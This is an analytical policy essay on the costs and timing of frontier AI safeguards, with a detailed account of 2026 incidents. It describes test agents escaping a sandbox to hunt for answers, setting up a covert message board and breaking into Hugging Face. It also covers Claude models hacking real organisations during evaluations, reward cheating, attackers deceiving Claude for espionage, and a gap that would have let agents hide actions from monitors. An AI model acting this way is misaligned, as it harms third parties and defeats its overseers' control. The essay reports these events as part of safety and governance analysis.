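The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's guardrails. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon and that the method was said to unlock Mythos's abilities. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It had received no written details of the concern. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that outsiders could not judge which account was right because the government had not published the order.

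The controls ended after 18 days. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic was already monitoring for misuse as part of its own safeguards, but it now had commitments to the government about that work and about future models.

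Anthropic made government interest almost certain when it told the world that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had wanted to launch fully. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond whatever their ideology. The OpenAI case supports this, so a developer that stays quiet about its model's dangers can't count on being left alone. Private caution probably affected when and how public control came more than whether it came at all.

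### Who changed their mind?

Politicians have shifted furthest toward supporting safeguards. In 2025 Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, but sixteen months into the same administration the president signed an order on testing frontier models. Transformer reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed the risks, was urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk", and that an industry-backed political committee had begun to endorse regulation. Cruz and the committee may have been following public opinion more than evidence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by contrast, treats the June order as proof that accelerationists were still in charge. That interpretation fits the order's text better than it fits what the Commerce Department did ten days later.

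Defenders of permissionless innovation mostly kept their position and began objecting to arbitrary controls. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, Pethokoukis (2026) conceded in May that Mythos had changed the political debate, but he did not concede that it had changed the right answer. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, welcomed the June order's rejection of mandatory licensing. After the Fable directive, he and Thierer warned in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* that the country might be heading for something worse than the licensing agency they had opposed a few weeks earlier. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes their prediction that arbitrary, unexplained controls would make companies "slow-walk new models".

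Others on the free-market side agreed. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) described "an ad hoc licensing regime" with secret standards. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) also suggested that the result might be worse than an FDA for AI. Ball had supported safeguards at the frontier before 2026, so he had less to revise. In *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional, he used an imaginary drug regulator to argue that the government had swung within weeks from "implausibly laissez-faire" to "incomprehensibly strict".

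Thierer and Chilson's complaint about the June directive is persuasive because it doesn't depend on AI being safe. Even someone who fears a catastrophe needs rules that developers can read and prepare for. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute, with clear criteria and technical evidence. Thierer and Chilson would still oppose giving the government that power, but they and Anthropic agree that no official should use it without having to explain why.

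## What do early safeguards cost, and do they help if rivals do without them?

Anthropic has published measurements for its main early safeguard, the Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers. When Sharma and colleagues ran an improved version on real conversations with Claude in early 2025, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, the model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14 per cent without them.

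Refusals and extra computing both then fell. By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had a version that refused 0.05 per cent of live requests, or about 500 per million, whereas the 2025 version added 3,800 refusals per million. The new version also needed less extra computing than the other systems they compared it with.

The computing bill can be large because the filters run on every exchange, including the great majority that have nothing to do with weapons. At the 2025 rate, a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay another $237 million. If the filters prevented half of a $100 billion harm, the break-even rule would justify them when the chance of that harm was more than about 0.5 per cent a year, compared with 0.1 per cent for a safeguard that costs $50 million. Monitoring AI agents is expensive too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging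 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

### Who gets refused, and who is exempt?

An average refusal rate doesn't show who gets refused. If biologists sent 1 per cent of all requests and received all the extra refusals, the 2025 filters would have refused 38 per cent of their requests and the 2026 filters 5 per cent. Refusals are probably less concentrated than that, but a virologist is bound to trigger a biology filter more often than a lawyer.

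Most people who get refused are harmless, even if the filter is good, because attackers are rare. If a filter refuses 500 requests in a million, and only one of the million comes from an attacker, at least 499 of the refusals fall on harmless users.

There is little public evidence about biologists whose requests were refused. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it acknowledged that its measures might occasionally affect legitimate queries, and OpenAI deliberately withholds practical virology detail from the general public. Security offers a more concrete example, though only one, of safeguards hindering the victim of an attack. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the safeguards on commercial models led the company's investigators to use an open-weight model instead.

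Developers try to reduce this burden by loosening safeguards for people they trust. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has required a model on general release to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, but has allowed the company to rely on access controls and monitoring for "sufficiently trusted users." OpenAI's framework also accepts trust as a safeguard, provided the company can argue that the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm.

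Developers cannot test a person's intentions, so they rely on things they can check. Anthropic grants exemptions to vetted organisations, which makes access easier for a university laboratory than for an independent researcher with the same skills and need.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for an exemption and 10 of them are malicious. A vetting process that rejects 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and 5 per cent of the honest ones would admit one malicious applicant and turn away about 500 honest ones. Vetting an organisation also doesn't guarantee that everyone connected with it is trustworthy. The outsiders who reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 included someone who worked for a third-party contractor.

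### What did defenders lose when Anthropic withheld Mythos?

People without access to a model get no use from it, whereas a filter removes only part of its usefulness. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, so more than half of the roughly 120 organisations that Anthropic was willing to serve, along with everyone it had not considered, had to keep searching for flaws with weaker tools.

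How much this harmed them depends on whether they could have fixed the flaws the model found. Mozilla's own engineers fixed theirs quickly, but many open-source projects already had more reports than they could handle, so giving more people the model would mostly have lengthened their queue. Organisations that had enough engineers to repair their own software but weren't invited, such as a medium-sized bank, probably lost the most.

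The complete lockout lasted at most a little over two months, because Anthropic had made Claude Fable 5 generally available by mid-June. But Fable's safeguards passed risky requests to a weaker model, so outside defenders still lacked Mythos's full ability to find security holes. Restricting a model for a few weeks while its first users repair widely used software is easy to defend. A restriction becomes harder to defend as rival models catch up, because attackers may have similar tools while many defenders are still waiting for access.

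### Can attackers simply use another model?

Google DeepMind concedes that attackers can switch to a less protected model. If they do, the safeguard burdens legitimate users while preventing little harm. How much harm it prevents depends on how many models have the safeguard and how hard it is to switch.

Suppose there are ten equally capable models, and m of them have a safeguard that never fails. An attacker picks a model at random and tries another if it refuses. If switching is free, the attacker keeps going until a model answers, so the safeguard stops nobody unless all ten models have it. If switching costs enough time or money that the attacker gives up after two refusals, the chance of stopping the attack is:

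(m ÷ 10) × ((m − 1) ÷ 9)

The last column of the table shows how far that chance would fall if one of the protected developers dropped its safeguard.

| Models with the safeguard | Attacks stopped if switching is free | If attackers give up after two refusals | If attackers never switch | One developer's contribution in the two-refusal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2% | 20% | 2 points |
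| 50% | 0% | 22% | 50% | 9 points |
| 90% | 0% | 80% | 90% | 18 points |

When attackers find it moderately hard to switch models, a developer's safeguard matters more once most rivals have one. It contributes eight times as much when 90 per cent of models are protected as when 20 per cent are, because an attacker it refuses is likely to be refused elsewhere too. When switching is effortless, attackers can move to any unprotected model, so the outcome depends on whether the last unprotected developer adds a safeguard.

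Real attackers don't choose at random. A well-informed group would go straight to a model it knows will answer, so it belongs in the free-switching column. Novices, the people the biology thresholds concern, are less likely to know which model to pick or how to run an open-weight one themselves. A safeguard that most developers share may therefore stop many novices but few professionals.

The calculation also assumes that the models are equally capable. If only one model can do something dangerous, its developer's safeguard applies everywhere that capability is available. The protection lasts until another model catches up. Open-weight models had been catching up in about four months on average. So a safeguard on the leading model is useful even if no rival copies it, but a trailing developer achieves much less by acting alone.

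In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their biology safeguards within 71 days of each other. But four days after the last of these changes, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. Attackers could remove its refusals, which gave them an alternative to the safeguarded models, though a slightly weaker one.

### When may OpenAI lower its safeguards?

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause on "marginal risk", the risk that a company's own model adds to what others have already created. The clause applies if another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could increase the danger everywhere and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its requirements for that capability.

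OpenAI may make the change only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and acknowledges the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

According to the switching calculation, the condition about overall risk is easy to meet if attackers can switch freely and hard to meet if they can't. The condition about staying more protective keeps OpenAI from leading a race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. If OpenAI blocks 90 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 30 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 31 per cent and still be more protective. If every other company had the same clause, they could all settle just above 30 per cent.

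Outsiders would also have difficulty checking which company was more protective. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and says it leaves unclear how much assurance would be enough.

OpenAI may change or remove the clause. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but none of the nine posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November announced a new version.

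### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic admits this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

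Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep the ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons, it thinks the industry would probably need security at about RAND's SL4, the second-highest level, but on its own it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

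A conditional promise to delay remains, but only for "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that accompany a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
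| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises don't cover a race in which some competitors are careful and others aren't, which is the case most likely to put pressure on Anthropic. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. If it believes that AI poses a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish its reasons, including a comparison with competitors and an account of what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board,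 must also approve the decision.

Anthropic's argument is a fair description of the pressure on a company that stops alone. But any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument to keep going, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The argument is also much weaker as an objection to safeguards that place little burden on a company, since a filter that refuses one request in 2,000 is unlikely to make a company lose its place at the frontier.

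GovAI, an AI governance research group, concludes in its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and points out that the new public reports still depend largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

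Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the pledge. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause in cases its competitor commitments don't cover. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, requires the company to share completely unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. It had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

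### The calls for a common pace

A company that fears falling behind if it acts alone has a reason to want everyone to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between major labs, but noted that they still faced other pressures to speed up. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead.

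On 30 November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers and societies choose to do. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help train its successors.

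Anthropic had already adopted a shorter wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company bars any new model that advances the frontier from being used in research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants everyone to wait between four and six times as long. The difference roughly indicates how much competition limits what a company will do alone.

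Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is poor evidence that the delay cost little.

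OpenAI had paused training of its own. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other labs were applying comparable standards. It argued that shared standards would let developers take more precautions without putting themselves at a disadvantage. These delays are evidence against the strongest version of the competition objection, since both companies slowed down without a law or binding agreement requiring it. But the delays were short, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

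### How would anyone check?

If a company slows down on the understanding that others will too, it needs to know whether they have. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

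The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives them only the access each evaluation needs, which is less than employees have. The pilot could still lead to fuller access. For now, outsiders can learn a good deal from it about particular risks, but probably not whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace.

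Measuring the pace is also difficult. OpenAI proposes limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so others can't verify them. A limit based mainly on perplexity could fail to account for some of the most important improvements.

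### Would coordination protect the leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complains, Freedom Bunker reports, that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without mentioning how to control the officials who could switch it off.

The worry about newcomers is reasonable. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 1 per cent of the budget for a company that spends $1 billion on development, but 20 per cent for one that spends $50 million. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a new company that reached the frontier would presumably lose that exemption just when it became a serious competitor.

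If the waiting period applied only to the most capable models, followers would have up to 90 days to catch up, so the delay would mostly hurt the leaders. If it applied to every developer, it would tend to preserve the current ranking. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export restrictions on advanced technology such as AI chips, which could slow Chinese competitors. That may improve safety, but it would also benefit Anthropic, and the proposal alone doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

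Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts believe it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

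Le Pogam's objection is much stronger against a common speed limit than against common safeguards. A speed limit restricts how quickly a newcomer can improve its model, which may be its only way to compete. The newcomer can still build a better model if every developer has to filter instructions for biological weapons, and established developers could reduce the burden further by publishing their methods or licensing their filters cheaply.

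## What did the incidents of 2026 show about waiting for harm?

Comparing early action with waiting is hard in biology, because no attack carried out with a model's help is publicly known. In cybersecurity, AI models have caused damage, and the developers have described the safeguards they had beforehand and what they changed afterwards.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping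 in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers deceived it about their purpose. The classifiers released with Claude Opus 4 four months earlier targeted biological weapons. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified victims and worked with the authorities. It later expanded its detection and built better classifiers for malicious activity, but did not report halting its own research.

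This incident is close to the best case for "observe and mitigate". Anthropic could cut the attackers off because it hosted the model, and it learned from the attack what to look for. But banning an account doesn't recover the data stolen from victims.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without open internet access. It also left off the safeguards that protect its public products, to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of the agents (copies of a model working on tasks independently) got onto the internet and searched for the test's answers. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face and obtained limited private data.

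The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents had set up an unauthorised message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, on 19 July, and the company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

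OpenAI could have acted sooner. The agents sent their first message on 12 May, 60 days before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know the board existed. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

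### Harm that nobody noticed

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software the model published online ran on 15 real systems.

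The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth case, which its first search had missed. Anthropic dated it to January 2026, so it had gone undetected for about seven months. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe.

Anyone who waits for harm before acting has to be able to detect it. When Anthropic moved engineers to security work in April 2026, it did not know that one of its models had already broken into a company in January. Representative Greg Casar argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic began its review only after a competitor's disclosure.

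Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. The first three cases involved 6 of the 141,006 runs. If a company checks a random 1 per cent of its runs, the chance that it picks at least one of those six is:

1 − 0.99^6 = about 6 per cent

If it checks 10 per cent, the chance is 47 per cent. A developer that plans to respond to harm as it appears therefore needs thorough monitoring from the start, which is one of the costly safeguards it meant to postpone by waiting.

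The total number of incidents is still unclear. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

### What the developers had to stop

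Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly its own staff's use of frontier models and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every training run or other model use that involved tools. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart.

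OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold. On 18 August, many projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The new monitoring covers all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity behind one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models.

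Fortune (2026) describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety. OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI's framework already required a halt. Some of the work would probably have stopped even without the break-in.

The new controls were not fully effective. InfoCom reports that on 20 September a model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

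Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it paused its higher-risk RL environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. At the end of August, some were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier.

Anthropic's early work that spring had also been disruptive, so not all the disruption from these stoppages can be blamed on acting late. In April the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also froze changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Anthropic could at least choose when to do this work, and it set conditions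 for each team to meet before returning to its old job.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison of the computing involved. If a halt idles the same computers that a safeguard would have slowed, the two cost the same when:

weeks of early monitoring = weeks of halt ÷ monitoring overhead

If monitoring adds 20 per cent to computing use, ten weeks of it uses as much computing as a two-week halt loses. Monitoring from the day of the agents' first message until the break-in would have used about 12 days' worth, slightly less than the halt. Monitoring for a full year beforehand would have used 73 days' worth, and OpenAI could not have known in May how soon a break-in would happen.

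So the saving in computing alone is a weak argument for acting early. The calculation leaves out the damage to Hugging Face, the other stoppages and the staff time, which all favour early monitoring. It also assumes that halted computers are idle, though a company can often use them for other work.

### Did the harm teach anything new?

The best argument for waiting is that the incidents led to more precise safeguards. OpenAI learned how much trouble came from tasks its models could not solve, and began rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that a test can be solved, state which systems are off limits, and check the sandbox before each test. A company working from theory alone might have focused on other problems.

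The new monitoring also looks effective. When OpenAI replayed the July activity with its expanded system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That test was somewhat generous, because OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. In the September escape, which was a fairer test, the system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

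But developers did not need the harm to invent most of these protections. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such a test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to allow hacking inside the sandbox, but developers can still monitor the sandbox during the test.

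The danger was also partly familiar. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems sometimes cheat to earn rewards, and Anthropic had seen milder forms of its models' behaviour before. In February 2026, it had discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of cheating.

Anthropic later ran an experiment that suggests what such early work might have prevented. It trained a model on 80 practice tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment used a far higher share of flawed tasks than ordinary training would, so it shows that the danger exists but not how much of it the spring clean-up removed.

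Investigations also take longer than the first response. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

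If Anthropic had acted only on its first explanation, it would have fixed the internet connection and paid too little attention to the models. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 per cent of the time.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and June, although OpenAI described some of these itself. Anthropic's later agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

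### Safeguards in the wrong place

The developers' early safeguards mostly protected the public from released models, whereas the break-ins of 2026 came from models that were being tested. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. Then, a company could reasonably assume that a model was fairly harmless until customers could use it.

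The developers had paid some attention to internal risks. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in a copy from before the July disclosures, lists preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" among its goals. Anthropic also did security work in the spring, before it knew of any break-in, but it admits that this work missed evaluations, above all those built by outside partners. That left evaluations, where the break-ins happened, unprotected.

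Government testers had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

A safeguard aimed at the right danger can still have a gap. Anthropic turned on its bioweapons classifiers in May 2025, but they did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. The Next Web reported the gap under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

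OpenAI has since extended its protections to earlier stages. It now sets separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing.

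Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the safety benefit of cutting models off from the internet would justify the burden for a company acting alone, InfoCom reports. He warned that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI was not entirely alone, because Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its change.

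| Safeguard | Introduced before or after known harm of that kind | Work halted or delayed | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology classifiers, May 2025 | Before | None reported | Did not cover contractors' chats until April 2026 |
| Anthropic's security work, from April 2026 | Before | Most new product features | Missed evaluations |
| Anthropic's overhaul of RL environments, April 2026 | Before the known break-ins, after signs of cheating | Changes frozen for about a month | Reviewers wrongly dismissed some alerts |
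| OpenAI's monitoring and isolation, from July 2026 | After | Two weeks of RL training, its largest planned run and many other projects | A model reached the internet in September |
| OpenAI's training without live internet, announced in October 2026 | After | 11 days of training before it restarted | None reported |

The last row doesn't mean that OpenAI's problem is solved. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times reported this in October.

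### How much carries over to biology?

The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but its victim could recover. A company can cancel stolen passwords, rebuild its servers and fix the flaw that let the intruders in. The damage stayed limited partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. An attacker with the same access who wanted to destroy data could have done much more harm. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, so limited damage in a first hacking incident is a poor reason to expect the same in biology.

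The July incidents also differ from the misuse that the biology thresholds address, which is people asking a model to help them cause harm. In July, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. The espionage campaign is a closer comparison. Its operators got past Claude's training by misleading it, and they succeeded against only a small number of their roughly thirty targets. That was a partial success for the defenders, but even a small number of successful biological attacks could be catastrophic.

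Suppose thirty groups each try once to carry out a biological attack, and safeguards stop each attempt independently with probability s. The chance of stopping all of them is:

s^30

Safeguards that stop 90 per cent of attempts have only a 4 per cent chance of stopping all thirty. At 99 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance would require stopping about 99.8 per cent of attempts. There would probably be far fewer attempts in biology than in hacking, which makes the task easier but would also give a developer fewer failed attempts to learn from before one succeeded.

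Developers can still use some methods that worked in cybersecurity. They can search stored conversations for attempts at misuse that nobody noticed at the time, and test new classifiers on them, as OpenAI did with the July activity. They can also check which uses of a model pass through the biology filters. This check could have found the gap in contractors' chats in 2025 without anyone having to exploit it first.
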